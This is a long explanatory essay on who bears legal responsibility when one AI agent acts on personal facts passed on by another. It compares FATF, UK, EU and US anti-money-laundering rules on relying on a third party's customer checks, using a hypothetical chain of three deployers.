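# Responsibility when one AI agent relies on facts about a person gathered by another agent

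## What it means for one agent to rely on another's facts about a person

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal, by taking actions of its own, such as filling in forms, sending messages or making payments, with little supervision at each step. Agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, along with facts about people, such as who a person is, what they earn and what they have given permission for. The receiving agent usually has no contact with the person and acts on the facts it was given. If a fact is wrong, someone has to be responsible for the result. Lawmakers have written few rules specifically for software agents, but many for banks in a similar position. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require banks and other firms to detect and prevent the use of criminal money, let one institution rely on another's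 checks on a customer under set conditions.

Suppose a company, deployer A, runs a personal assistant agent for Amara. A deployer is the person or company that runs an agent and can be held legally responsible for it. The assistant records Amara's date of birth, address, income and spending limit of €2,000. Amara wants a new account, so the assistant passes these facts to the agent of a broker, deployer B. The broker's agent then passes them to deployer C's account-opening agent. Each transfer is a handoff. The agent that passes facts on is the supplying agent, and the one that acts on them is the relying agent. The broker's agent is both. One of the four facts is wrong, and deployer C's agent opens or refuses the account based on it.

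The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), listed paying for goods, booking flights and helping with household finances among the things personal agents could be doing.

### Kinds of fact and kinds of error

Amara's date of birth and address are facts of identity, and documents from outside the chain can confirm them. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, says in its standing advice, the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), that the best proofs of identity are the documents hardest to obtain illicitly or to counterfeit. Amara's income is a fact about her circumstances. Banks collect many such facts (occupation, source of wealth, the purpose of the account), partly from what customers declare, and unlike a date of birth, these facts go out of date.

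The €2,000 limit describes authority that Amara granted. Only Amara or a trustworthy record of what she said can confirm it, not a passport or register. Banks face this problem when one person acts for another, and the Basel Committee asks them to verify that the customer authorised that person. Payment companies are trying to provide this evidence for software agents with a mandate, a signed digital record of what a person has allowed an agent to do.

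An assistant may also add things Amara never told it. It might infer from months of purchases that she is self-employed and record that beside her date of birth. Banks draw inferences too, such as a customer's risk rating, but they handle them differently from the underlying facts. A bank that relies on another institution's identity check must still judge for itself whether the customer is high-risk and whether her transactions look suspicious. A plain handoff between software agents doesn't require that separation. "Self-employed" can arrive in the same list and format as the date of birth, with no indication of which one came from a passport.

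Any of these facts can go bad in several ways:

- It was false when the assistant collected it. Amara mistyped the year, or the assistant misread a scan. Every later agent then copies the error faithfully, so comparing the copies along the chain turns up nothing. Only an outside source will.
- Somebody's agent altered it in transit. The assistant's record reads "up to €2,000, ask first above €500", and the broker's agent shortens this to "€2,000". Here comparing copies does work, provided someone kept the original. The Basel Committee has banks keep both the documents they saw and the details they typed into their own systems, which makes that comparison possible.
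- It was true once. Amara has moved house. Without a date beside the address, nobody downstream can tell how old it is, and banks are supposed to review their records regularly for this reason.
- It is true, and somebody uses it for another purpose. Amara gave her income so that the assistant could plan a household budget, and deployer C's agent uses it to set an overdraft. No check on accuracy would catch this, because nothing is inaccurate.

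The type of error affects who could have prevented it. Deployer A was best placed to catch the mistyped year, and deployer B the shortened limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes a more general hazard in long chains. It argues that an agent which complies with any request short of a clear violation acts as an "unthinking router" and lets small mismatches pass downstream. It proposes that agents stop and query requests that are ambiguous in context. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, and it deals more with instructions than with facts. Querying might well catch a spending limit that had lost its conditions, but it would help much less with a wrong year of birth, which does not look ambiguous.

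### Customer due diligence, and why banks would rather not repeat it

Customer due diligence (CDD), also called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, covers the checks AML rules require on who a customer is, who owns or controls it, and what the relationship is for. With a private customer like Amara, a bank takes her details, verifies them against reliable and independent documents, checks whether she is acting for someone else, and finds out what she wants the account for. Afterwards it monitors the account for activity that does not fit what it knows about her. A bank that cannot complete the checks should not open the account, although it may sometimes finish verifying after the relationship has begun.

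Because of that rule, a small error can cause Amara considerable trouble. Suppose deployer C is a bank and the date of birth it received does not match her passport. If nobody can resolve the mismatch, the Basel Committee advises the bank to refuse or block the account and consider reporting the matter to the authorities. If the checks raise a real suspicion of crime, the bank should file a report and make sure the customer does not learn of it, even indirectly. In a bad case, a typing error could therefore lead to a refusal that the bank is not allowed to explain fully.

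Using another institution's checks saves time and spares the customer from producing the same papers at every institution she approaches. An institution that already knows her holds most of what the next one needs. According to the Basel Committee's *Sound management of risks related to money laundering and financing of terrorism*, an earlier version of the same guidance, banks that work by telephone or over the internet, or that have few branches, tend to use third parties more. Banks with foreign subsidiaries often have one part of the group introduce its customers to another.

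The Committee also gives a reason for caution, though in a slightly different setting. A new customer may fund her account from one in her own name at another bank that follows the same standard. This offers some comfort, but the new bank should still do its own due diligence, because the old one may have asked her to leave over a concern about illicit activity. A copy of the old bank's identity check would not reveal that concern, because it would show only what the bank looked at when she became a customer.

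### Reliance, outsourcing and legal agency

A bank that does not want to do the checks itself can use checks that another institution made for its own purposes, or it can hire someone to do them on the bank's behalf. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering (AML) standards, distinguishes these two arrangements in an interpretive note to its rule on third parties. Its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, reproduces the note in *Recommendation 17*.

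In reliance, the third party usually has its own relationship with the customer, separate from the one the customer is about to form with the bank. It has applied its own procedures, and the bank uses the result instead of repeating the work. In outsourcing, the other party applies the bank's procedures on the bank's behalf and under its control. The FATF rule covers only reliance, and among other things it requires the third party to be subject to anti-money-laundering duties and supervision itself. An outsourced checker may have no such duties or supervision. The Basel Committee observes that countries typically place fewer restrictions on who can do outsourced checks, and often compensate by prescribing the arrangements and the record-keeping.

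Outsourcing often makes the checker the bank's agent in the legal sense, which differs from the sense in "software agent". A legal agent is an extension of its principal, so a customer who deals with a bank's agent "is legally dealing with the bank itself", as the Basel Committee puts it in the earlier guidance. A software agent is a program that acts, and calling it an agent does not determine its legal position. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, quotes the usual United States definition, under which agency arises when a principal shows assent to another acting on its behalf and subject to its control, and the other consents. It is hard to see how a program could give consent that a court would recognise. The firm expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the program authorised the conduct.

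A company that supplies software can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, whose AI tools screened job applicants, was an agent of the employers that used the tools.

Amara's chain does not fit these categories neatly. Deployer A has its own relationship with her and collected the facts by its own methods, which looks like reliance. But a company is not under AML supervision just because it runs a personal assistant, so a bank following the FATF standard could not treat A's record as another institution's CDD. Deployer B, the broker, is easier to classify. Banks routinely use third parties, including mortgage brokers and deposit brokers, to apply their identification rules. If deployer C gave the broker its requirements and a written contract, the broker is an outsourced checker and quite possibly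 C's legal agent, in which case dealing with the broker is much like dealing with C. Without such a contract, the broker is an unrelated party forwarding a message. The facts could look identical in both cases, but their legal weight would depend on an agreement that the message does not show.

### Why the software itself cannot answer

Whatever the arrangement, current law does not hold the program responsible. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement on harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative, published it in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility must fall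 among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them.

*New tech old law part 2*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that a company is generally not vicariously liable for an AI tool it uses. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, but a tool cannot itself be liable, so there is no liability to pass on to the company. Amara would therefore need to show that a company in the chain, or one of its employees, was at fault, for instance in how it tested or supervised the agent. That may not be difficult. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and a deployer would struggle to argue that a miscopied number was unforeseeable. Makers of general-purpose models face less risk. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026)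 reports the Taskforce's view that they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

A Canadian airline tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares by arguing that the chatbot should count as a separate legal entity, but a tribunal held the airline liable. In California, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit still calls the US position unsettled, and expects responsibility to become harder to divide as agents from different vendors form chains.

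The principal may also bear the consequences. If the assistant commits Amara to something beyond her €2,000, whether the deal binds her is likely to depend on the authority she actually gave, whether her setup gave others reason to rely on the agent, and what confirmations the process included.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) argues for limited legal personhood for AI, on the ground that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some of an AI's actions to developers, operators or users. Amara's difficulty seems to be that her chain already contains three deployers she could sue, and she has no rule for choosing among them. Making the AI a fourth defendant would not supply that rule.

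### Checking, paying and putting the record right

Responsibility for Amara's wrong date of birth can mean having to check it, pay for the loss, or explain the decision and correct the record. Different bodies of law govern these duties, which may fall on different companies.

Under anti-money-laundering (AML) law, a bank owes the state a duty to check its customers, and a supervisor can enforce that duty even if nobody lost money. Under the FATF standard, a bank that relies on another institution's check remains ultimately responsible if the check fails. The United States departs from this rule of retained responsibility by excusing banks that relied reasonably. A bank that outsources the check also keeps the duty. So if deployer C is a bank, it cannot defend itself to its supervisor by blaming deployer A's carelessness. But a fine for the failure would punish C without compensating Amara.

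Private law determines who bears Amara's loss. According to the Taskforce's analysis, as Freshfields report it, companies in an AI supply chain will generally divide liability mainly by contract, and negligence often governs where no contract applies. A contract might therefore require deployer A to reimburse deployer C for an error that C had a duty to catch. Such contracts do not bind Amara. To recover in negligence, she has to prove that someone was careless and that she would otherwise have avoided the loss. The second point is difficult to prove if nobody can reconstruct what C's agent would have done with the right date. A company faces a greater risk of liability for a false statement if it adopted the AI's output as its own, so a broker that forwards Amara's details under its own name probably takes on more risk than one that marks them as unverified and from A. If nobody was at fault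 and no product liability rule applies, Amara bears the loss.

The duty to explain and correct comes mainly from data protection law, and a company can owe it to Amara even if nobody was careless and she lost nothing. It falls chiefly on the data controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. Existing obligations under the UK's data protection regulation continue to apply to agents, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026), a legal commentary on the first report on the subject by the ICO, the UK regulator. A chapter of the ICO's report, *Data protection and privacy risks*, calls it essential to identify "one or more data controllers" if controls on highly autonomous systems are to work. Amara's chain could easily have three. Each may hold its own copy of her details, and correcting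 deployer A's copy does not by itself correct the other two. If the broker's agent changed the spending limit, A's record was right, and Amara could inspect it, find nothing wrong, and still not know why deployer C treated her as it did.

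## International, British and EU rules: the relying institution stays responsible

Suppose Amara has an account at one bank and wants another at deployer C, also a bank. C wants to use the first bank's checks instead of making its own. FATF's Recommendation 17 lets countries allow this on certain conditions, and British and EU law turn those conditions into binding rules. All three leave C responsible if the first bank failed to check Amara properly, so most of the conditions concern what C must be able to see and demand from the first bank.

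### The conditions in FATF Recommendation 17

FATF (2012) adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. Each country implements them through its own law. A country may forbid reliance altogether. If it allows reliance, it should hold the relying institution to these conditions:

- It may use another institution's work for three parts of CDD: identifying the customer and verifying who she is, doing the same for the people who ultimately own or control a customer, and understanding what the relationship is for.
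- It must obtain the information from those checks immediately.
- It must satisfy itself that the source, meaning the institution that made the checks, will provide copies of the identity documents on request and without delay.
- It must satisfy itself that the source answers to a regulator or supervisor for its CDD and record-keeping, and has measures in place to comply.
- The source must be in a country that the national authorities accept, having considered the level of risk there.
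- It keeps the ultimate responsibility for the checks.

Under the standard, C receives Amara's name, date of birth and address on the first day, but the scan of her passport can stay at the first bank until C asks for it. C can request the evidence when something looks wrong, or review a sample of files to check the quality of the first bank's work. In a plain handoff between software agents, the relying agent gets the data but no right to the evidence.

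C cannot inspect the first bank's procedures in depth, but a supervisor can, and it can punish failures. That is presumably why the standard requires a supervised source. It also explains why the source's country matters, since a supervisor in a badly run system offers C little assurance.

An institution may not rely on another for the fourth part of CDD, ongoing monitoring. The first bank cannot monitor Amara's new account for C because it does not see what happens there. C must also keep its own record of her details current, even though the first bank may well learn of a new address before C does. If a fact was correct when C received it in January but is out of date by June, C is responsible for updating it.

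It is odd to rely on another firm to establish the purpose of a customer relationship. The first bank asked Amara why she wanted an account there, and her answer may have little to do with why she wants one at C. Jersey, a British Crown dependency with its own AML rules, requires the relying firm to do this work itself. Under the handbook of its financial regulator, the JFSC, a firm must always assess the customer's risk, find out the purpose and nature of the relationship, scrutinise transactions and keep documents up to date. It may rely on another firm to identify the customer and anyone acting for her, and to verify that person's authority to act. This roughly separates facts that are the same at any firm from judgements that depend on the new relationship.

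### Regulation 39 in the United Kingdom

The British version is regulation 39 of the main AML regulations, *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017). It lets a firm rely on a third party for the identity and purpose checks, but the firm remains liable for "any failure to apply such measures".

That wording makes C liable for failures of checking, not for every false fact. Suppose an impostor used a forged passport to open the account at the first bank in Amara's name, and the bank was deceived even though it did everything the rules require. C may not be liable, because the bank applied the measures. If the first bank never looked at the passport, C is liable even if C chose its source carefully, because regulation 39 has no exception for that. The regulation does not settle whether a clerk who examined a genuine passport but typed 1978 instead of 1987 failed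 to verify, or verified properly and kept a bad record. Software agents will often make errors of this kind.

A relying firm must immediately obtain all the information it needs about the customer, any beneficial owner (a person who ultimately owns or controls the customer) and anyone acting on the customer's behalf. It must also make arrangements with the source that let it get copies of the identification data and documents immediately on request, and oblige the source to keep those copies for the statutory period, generally five years after the business relationship ends. The regulation doesn't require the arrangements to be in writing, though a firm would struggle to prove unwritten ones to its supervisor.

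The reference to people acting on a customer's behalf matters for agents because British firms, like Jersey firms, may rely on another firm's check that somebody had authority to act for the customer. Amara's €2,000 limit is a fact of this general type. But the rule is meant for cases such as a son with power of attorney or a director who signs for a company. The check establishes that the person holds the authority, and it was not designed to convey a limit with conditions attached, such as "ask first above €500". Since October 2020 the regulation has also allowed reliance for a separate duty, under which firms must compare what they learn about a company's owners with the public register and report discrepancies to the register's keeper.

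A British firm can rely on another firm subject to the same regulations, a foreign business under equivalent rules and supervision, or an organisation whose members are such firms. Firms in the European Economic Area had their own category until the end of 2020. Parliament's post-Brexit amendments removed it, so a French bank must now qualify like any other foreign business.

Before 30 June 2026, a British firm could not rely on a source established in a "high-risk third country". AAT Comment's *Updated list of high-risk and other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026) explains that this term covered both of FATF's lists, the black list of countries subject to a call for action and the longer grey list of countries under increased monitoring. An amendment replaced the term with "FATF call for action country", which confines the ban to the black list. At the start of 2026, that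 list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A firm may now rely on a bank in a grey-list country if the bank meets the test of equivalent rules and supervision, but the firm has to make more of that judgement itself. The amended paragraph still defines "high-risk third country", although it no longer uses the phrase.

Regulation 39 also covers outsourcing. A firm may apply its checks through an agent or an outside provider, as long as the firm remains liable under the arrangements between them. The provider can be any person, other than an employee, who carries out a process the firm would otherwise carry out itself. A software company such as deployer A could therefore do identity checks for C under C's procedures, but C could not rely on checks that A had made for its own purposes. C remains liable whether it outsources its checks or relies on another firm's.

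The tax authority HMRC supervises some kinds of business for AML purposes. *ECSH33550*, a page of guidance for HMRC's own compliance staff, tells them to ask a business why it considers relying on others necessary and how it satisfies itself that it can meet its CDD obligations. HMRC also has its staff check that businesses that others rely on keep the records they may be asked for.

### Articles 48 to 50 of the EU regulation

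The EU has so far regulated reliance through directives, which each member state turns into national law. From 10 July 2027, a single regulation, 2024/1624, will apply directly across the Union. Its *Article 48 General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) sets the general rule. An "obliged entity" is any firm with AML duties. Such a firm may rely on another for the same three checks that FATF allows, if the source applies the regulation's CDD and record-keeping rules, or equivalent ones abroad, and is under matching supervision. The relying firm remains ultimately responsible for those checks.

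EU law limits reliance more tightly than British law when it comes to authority to act for a customer. The regulation lists the parts of CDD and allows reliance only for the first three points. Verifying that someone who claims to act for a customer has permission is a separate, later point, as is finding out the customer's occupation, so C would have to do both itself if it were an EU bank. It could rely on the first bank for Amara's date of birth, but not for her job or for anyone's right to act in her name. It is doubtful that a personal assistant agent counts as someone claiming to act for her, since the rule refers to persons and software is not one. The safest reading for C is that somebody must still establish what Amara authorised.

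The EU's *Article 49 Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024) requires the relying firm to obtain the necessary information about the source's checks. The firm must also take all necessary steps to ensure that the source will provide, on request, copies of the information used to identify the customer, the supporting documents or other trustworthy sources used to verify it, and anything collected on the purpose of the relationship. The evidence can include data from electronic identification, so a source that holds a reliable digital credential does not need a passport scan. A written agreement must specify how the source will send the information and documents.

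The EU deadline for both the information and the copies is "without delay and in any case within 5 working days", whereas FATF and the UK require the information "immediately". Five days is reasonable when a compliance officer has to find a file, but an account-opening agent could accept Amara, issue a card and let her spend within five minutes. A right to see the evidence within a week would therefore help C repair a mistake but rarely prevent one. The article doesn't stop C from waiting for the documents before it opens the account, but agents are commercially attractive partly because they avoid such waits.

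EU firms must weigh geographical risk and any official guidance when relying on foreign firms, and may not rely on firms in countries identified under the regulation's own procedures. Those procedures cover countries with less serious weaknesses in their AML systems as well as the worst cases, so the EU ban looks likely to be wider than the British one has been since June 2026, and a bank operating in both places will need a separate list of excluded countries for each.

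Much of the detail is still to come. The EU's *Article 50 Guidelines on reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) requires the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA, to issue guidelines by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply. They must cover when a firm may rely on information that another collected, including in remote checks, the roles and responsibility of each firm involved, and how supervisors should approach the practice. AMLA appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026. Its February 2026 planning list, *Annex XI Planning on RTS/ITS/GL* (2026), has no entry for Article 50, though it gives dates for other guidelines as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027. For most items on the list, AMLA allows one or two quarters between consultation and final draft. If it follows the same schedule here, it would have to consult by about spring 2027, and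 firms would have little time to adjust their written agreements.

AMLA has moved faster on the work that no firm can hand over. On 2 December 2026 it published guidelines on how firms assess risk across their business and monitor customers. According to Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, the monitoring guidelines stress that firms need to know who owns a customer and notice when that changes. Even an accurate copy of an old check does not show whether ownership has changed since.

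### Firms in the same group

All three sets of rules are looser for a firm that relies on another company in its own group, and the basic conditions are the same in each. The group must apply common CDD, record-keeping and AML programmes that meet the legal standard, and an authority must supervise those programmes at group level. Under FATF's version, national authorities may then accept that the group programme satisfies the requirements on access to copies and the source's own compliance. They may also drop the condition about countries if the group's policies reduce the risk enough.

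The British rule is more lenient in one respect, because under Regulation 39 the supervisor treats a firm relying on a group company as having met the requirements both to obtain the information and to have arrangements for copies. This assumes that the group company did supply the information, but C would not need a separate agreement with a sister bank. Under the EU rules, an internal group procedure can replace the written agreement. Both also let a firm rely on a group branch or subsidiary in a country where reliance is otherwise prohibited, if the group conditions are met. The British text adds that the branch or subsidiary must comply fully with group policy.

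The British concession covers the information and the arrangements, but a separate paragraph, which it does not change, makes the relying firm liable for any failure. If C's sister bank never looked at Amara's passport, C has still failed to check her.

The exemption makes sense because the same procedures apply across the group and one supervisor can follow a customer's file from one company to another. A deployer that runs several agents might claim to be in a similar position, since it writes all their instructions and can read all their logs, but it has no equivalent supervisor unless it is a regulated firm. Shared procedures also spread mistakes. Two branches using the same faulty form will both omit the same question, and two agents built on the same model may misread a smudged digit in the same way.

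### When the source relied on someone else

The rules described so far assume that the source made the checks itself. Suppose instead that the first bank checked Amara's passport, a second bank relied on the first, and C wants to rely on the second. Regulation 39 and the EU articles don't expressly forbid this, but they make it awkward. British law requires C to be able to get copies from the second bank immediately on request, but the second bank may never have held any and may have only a right to ask the first for them. In the EU, the second bank would have five working days to produce documents for C, but the first bank could lawfully take all five to send them to the second.

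C would also be liable for failures by a bank it has no arrangement with. If the first bank did not check Amara's passport, the second bank and C have both failed in their own duties to check her. C may not know that the first bank was involved, and would have the least means of discovering the failure.

British practice discourages such chains. According to Ocorian, a compliance services firm, an outsourced checker may pass tasks on to another provider if its contract allows, but a firm that others rely on is typically expected to do the work itself, because the others trust that firm in particular. This restriction follows from the logic of the interpretive note to FATF's rule, in which the source applies its own procedures to its own customer. A bank that only forwards another bank's result has applied no procedure that C could assess.

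Ocorian also states that the source must consent to being relied upon. The UK's 2007 regulations expressly required consent. The replacement provision, regulation 39, does not use the word, but it requires arrangements that bind the source to keep documents and supply copies, and a firm cannot make those without the source's agreement. The source therefore knows that someone is relying on it, and roughly for what. It has some reason to refuse, since it takes on storage, paperwork and perhaps a contractual risk for a customer whose new account earns it nothing.

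Consent is almost entirely missing from Amara's chain of agents. Deployer A's assistant sent her details to a broker. The assistant may have no indication that deployer C's agent will use them to open an account, and it has not agreed with anyone to keep the original record. Like the middle bank in the example, the broker's agent has no passport to show. An institution applying the bank rules strictly could not treat that agent's message as a completed check and would have to go back to a source that saw the evidence.

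Industry guidance explains how a firm should decide whether to rely on a source. The main British text is the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group's *Prevention of money laundering/combating terrorist financing* (2017), written for the financial sector. According to the law firm Howard Kennedy, the version in force under the 2007 regulations supplied standard certificates for sources to complete. Firms were also expected to make the decision within a risk-based framework and to set out clearly in their anti-money-laundering policies when reliance may be justified. A firm therefore needed a reason for relying as well as a certificate, and the later cases over the Solo Group brokers partly concerned firms that had only the certificates.

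### Whether retained responsibility defeats its own purpose

Much of the case for keeping C responsible is that C chooses whether to accept the first bank's work. Responsibility gives C a reason to care about the quality of checks it cannot directly control. If it weren't responsible for bad checks, C would have little reason to ask how the first bank operates and some reason to prefer whichever source approved customers fastest. Keeping C responsible also gives the supervisor a firm within reach when the source is abroad or has closed, and it prevents responsibility from passing back along a chain to a firm that nobody can find.

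The main objection is that firms respond by repeating the checks, so the customer produces her passport again and nobody saves anything. A sensible bank might still repeat them. Suppose, using invented figures, that C's own check costs £20 a customer, and that C's staff fail to do it properly for 2 customers in 1,000 while the first bank's staff fail for 5. For every 1,000 customers, relying on the first bank saves C £20,000 and adds three failures. C gains only if each extra failure costs it less than about £6,700 in fines, remedial work and lost business. A bank that fears larger fines will do its own checks, and so will a bank that cannot tell whether the other bank's failure rate is 5 in 1,000 or 50.

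The conditions on reliance ease that second difficulty by letting C demand copies, so it can check a sample. On the same figures, checking one file in 20 would cost about £1 a customer. C is still liable for failures in the files it did not check. The United States excuses a bank from this remaining liability if its reliance was reasonable, which makes reliance more attractive and gives the bank less reason to check more than the excuse requires.

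There is some evidence that the objection describes real behaviour. The Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Association of Taxation Technicians, which represent British tax advisers, raised it when the government consulted on the money laundering regulations in 2021. Tax Adviser's *Review of the UK's Anti-Money Laundering and Combatting the Financing of Terrorism* (2021) reports that the two bodies told the government that, in their experience, very few firms use the reliance provisions, because firms remain open to sanction if the other firm's CDD is defective. They also complained that unclear rules push businesses into more checks than the law requires. This is testimony from one profession with an interest in lighter rules, and it doesn't include a count of firms, but the reason they gave is the one the calculation would predict.

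By contrast, the law firm Appleby's *Anti Money Laundering* describes reliance in Jersey as "well utilised", although firms there also keep overall responsibility for CDD. Retained responsibility therefore can't by itself explain why British tax advisers avoid the practice. A likelier explanation is that much of Jersey's business involves several regulated firms serving the same client at once, whereas a small tax practice usually meets its client anyway and can check the passport in person. No regulator appears to publish figures on how many customers firms accept through reliance, so it is unclear how far retained responsibility deters its use.

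Reliance was common, but firms did not always use it carefully. When Jersey's regulator reviewed reliance across a range of firms between late 2019 and early 2020, it made 54 findings, several of which covered more than one kind of breach. Appleby argues that repeating the identification of a shared customer adds no value, provided the first firm did it properly. But C cannot know whether the first bank did it properly without checking some evidence, and a second check is most useful when the first one failed. If the two banks' failures in the earlier figures were independent, both would fail for only 1 customer in 100,000. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a good forgery might fool both banks, but repeating the check still gives some protection, despite the nuisance.

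To avoid some of the repetition, the tax bodies proposed that public agencies such as Companies House, the UK's company register, check the information they publish well enough for firms to rely on it for CDD. Each firm would then consult one verified source, and none would need to copy a competitor's work or vouch for it. This would work for facts that a public body can establish, such as a date of birth or a company's directors, but not for Amara's spending limit.

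Software may also remove much of the objection to leaving C responsible. If C's agent can read an identity document again for a few pence, C saves almost nothing by relying on an earlier check. This argument is weaker for authority than for identity. To repeat the check on Amara's spending limit, C's agent would have to ask Amara, and she would gain little from using an agent if she had to confirm the same limit to every agent in the chain.

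## The United States rule: a bank is excused if its reliance was reasonable

If deployer C is an American bank, it can avoid responsibility for the first bank's failure to check Amara, as long as it arranged its reliance properly beforehand. This exemption covers only C's customer identification programme (CIP), the written procedures a bank uses to satisfy itself that it knows who a new customer is. C keeps its other AML duties, such as monitoring the account.

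### The conditions in 31 CFR 1020.220

The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the government's online text of the regulation, lists four facts that C must obtain from Amara before it opens an account: her name, date of birth, address and an identification number. C must then verify her identity within a reasonable time, from documents, from other sources such as a credit reporting agency, or from both. Paragraph (a)(6) lets C leave any of these procedures to another financial institution on these conditions:

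- The two institutions share the customer. Amara must have, or be opening, an account or a similar formal relationship with the source.
- C's reliance is "reasonable under the circumstances", a phrase the regulation does not define.
- The source is subject to a rule that requires it to run an AML programme, and a federal financial regulator supervises it.
- The source has signed a contract requiring it to certify to C every year that it has implemented its AML programme, and that it or its agent will perform the specified parts of C's CIP.

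The source carries out C's procedures rather than its own. This looks more like outsourcing than reliance, but the source does it for a customer it shares with C. The words "or its agent" also allow a longer chain than British practice encourages. C could be excused even if the person who looked at Amara's passport worked for a contractor of the first bank.

Paragraph (a)(6) omits two of FATF's conditions. It does not require C to obtain Amara's information immediately, and it gives C no right to copies of her documents. Copies may not exist, because the rule does not require banks to keep them. In 2002 the agencies that wrote the rule had proposed that banks keep a copy of every identity document they relied on. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), the final rule with its official explanation, records objections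 that shops taking store-card applications had no copiers at the till, that copies could help identity thieves, and that photographs on file could invite claims of discrimination. The agencies instead required only a description of each document, giving its type, number, place of issue, and dates of issue and expiry. The description need not include a date of birth, so it might not help anyone notice a mistyped birth year.

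That error might not break the rule anyway. The Treasury Department and the other agencies explained that a bank must confirm enough of the facts it collected to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, but need not establish that every fact is accurate. C could comply with a wrong year of birth on file, and so would not need to be excused. The error could still harm Amara if C's agent used the date to decide what to offer her.

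The rule has even less to do with Amara's spending limit. The 2002 proposal would have made banks identify everyone with power to sign on an account, but the agencies dropped this requirement after banks objected that it would be enormously burdensome. The agencies kept a duty to look into people with authority over an account only where the customer is a company or other body that the bank cannot identify in the usual ways. For an individual like Amara, the CIP contains no check on what she authorised someone else to do, so there is no check for another institution to take over or for C to be excused from.

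### What the agencies promised in 2003

The regulation lets a bank rely on another institution's identity checks but does not specify what happens when those checks fail. The Treasury Department and five banking agencies addressed this in the explanation they published with the final rule. They had received about 500 comments on their proposals, including requests from many banks to share identity checks. Some banks pointed out that one customer might hold a credit card, a mortgage and a brokerage account with three companies in the same group, and each company would have to identify her separately.

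The agencies agreed, and went further than FATF does. They wrote that a relying bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure to carry out the checks adequately, provided the bank can establish that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the required contracts and certifications. If any condition is not met, the bank remains "solely responsible" for applying its own programme to each customer.

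C therefore has to prove its case, including its reliance on the first bank for Amara in particular. The contract and certificate are meant to show how far C relies on the first bank. If they leave this unclear, C must be able to show in some other way when it was relying on the first bank for a particular customer. This stops C from finding a gap in Amara's file and only then deciding that someone else was responsible for the file. A log from C's account-opening agent could easily supply this evidence if it recorded at the time whose check the agent used.

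The release is also all or nothing. If C chose its source carefully and reviewed its work but forgot to collect this year's certificate, the agencies' wording puts C in the same position as a bank that never asked for one. C also learns little about Amara from even a valid certificate. The source certifies only that it has an AML programme and promises to perform the checks, so the certificate can be true even if her file is empty.

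The agencies treated a bank's own agents differently. They confirmed that a bank may have a car dealer or mortgage broker verify a borrower's identity when the dealer or broker acts as its agent in making the loan, but then, "in contrast to the reliance provision", the bank is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. If deployer B, the broker in Amara's chain, checks her passport on C's behalf, C is responsible for B's mistakes however good the contract is. The agencies gave no reason beyond the general principle that a bank is responsible for work it gives to an agent. A practical justification would be that a car dealer wants the sale to go through and may have no AML supervisor, whereas a federally regulated source has one.

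It is now less certain that the 2003 promise still represents the official view. In June 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four banking agencies proposed identification rules for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency. The reliance clause in FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) is nearly identical to the one for banks, but the explanation of it is different. FinCEN and the agencies say the clause would leave the issuer's obligation unchanged, and the issuer "would remain responsible for its compliance".

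That may mean only that an issuer must still have a proper programme, of which sensible reliance can be a part. The agencies describe the proposal as consistent with the bank rule, which supports this reading. But the plain sense of the words is closer to the British position, and the agencies did not repeat the promise made to banks in 2003, even though the clause they were explaining in 2026 is nearly the same. An American bank that expects to be excused is therefore relying on a paragraph of explanation from 2003.

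### Securities brokers and investment advisers

The requirement that the source be under an AML programme rule almost immediately caused a problem for securities brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. Their identification rule has the same reliance clause, and many of their customers come through investment advisers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the larger advisers, which satisfies half of the condition, but no AML programme rule applied to them. FinCEN had proposed one in May 2003 but had not finalised it.

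In February 2004 SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action against a securities broker that treated a registered adviser as if it were subject to such a rule. The letter was to lapse after one year, or sooner if the rule took effect. The rule did not take effect, and the staff renewed the letter. The SEC's *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (3 December 2025) lists twelve earlier extensions and adds a thirteenth, to 1 January 2028, almost 24 years after the first letter.

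No rule for advisers was pending between November 2008, when FinCEN withdrew its proposal, and September 2015, when it issued another. The staff extended the letter four times in that period. FinCEN adopted a rule in August 2024, to take effect in January 2026, but before then it postponed the date to January 2028. It also plans to revisit which advisers the rule should cover. InvestmentNews' *FinCEN formally delays RIA money laundering rule amid industry pressure* reports that supporters of the delay stressed the cost and difficulty of building AML programmes, and that transparency organisations were among those who objected.

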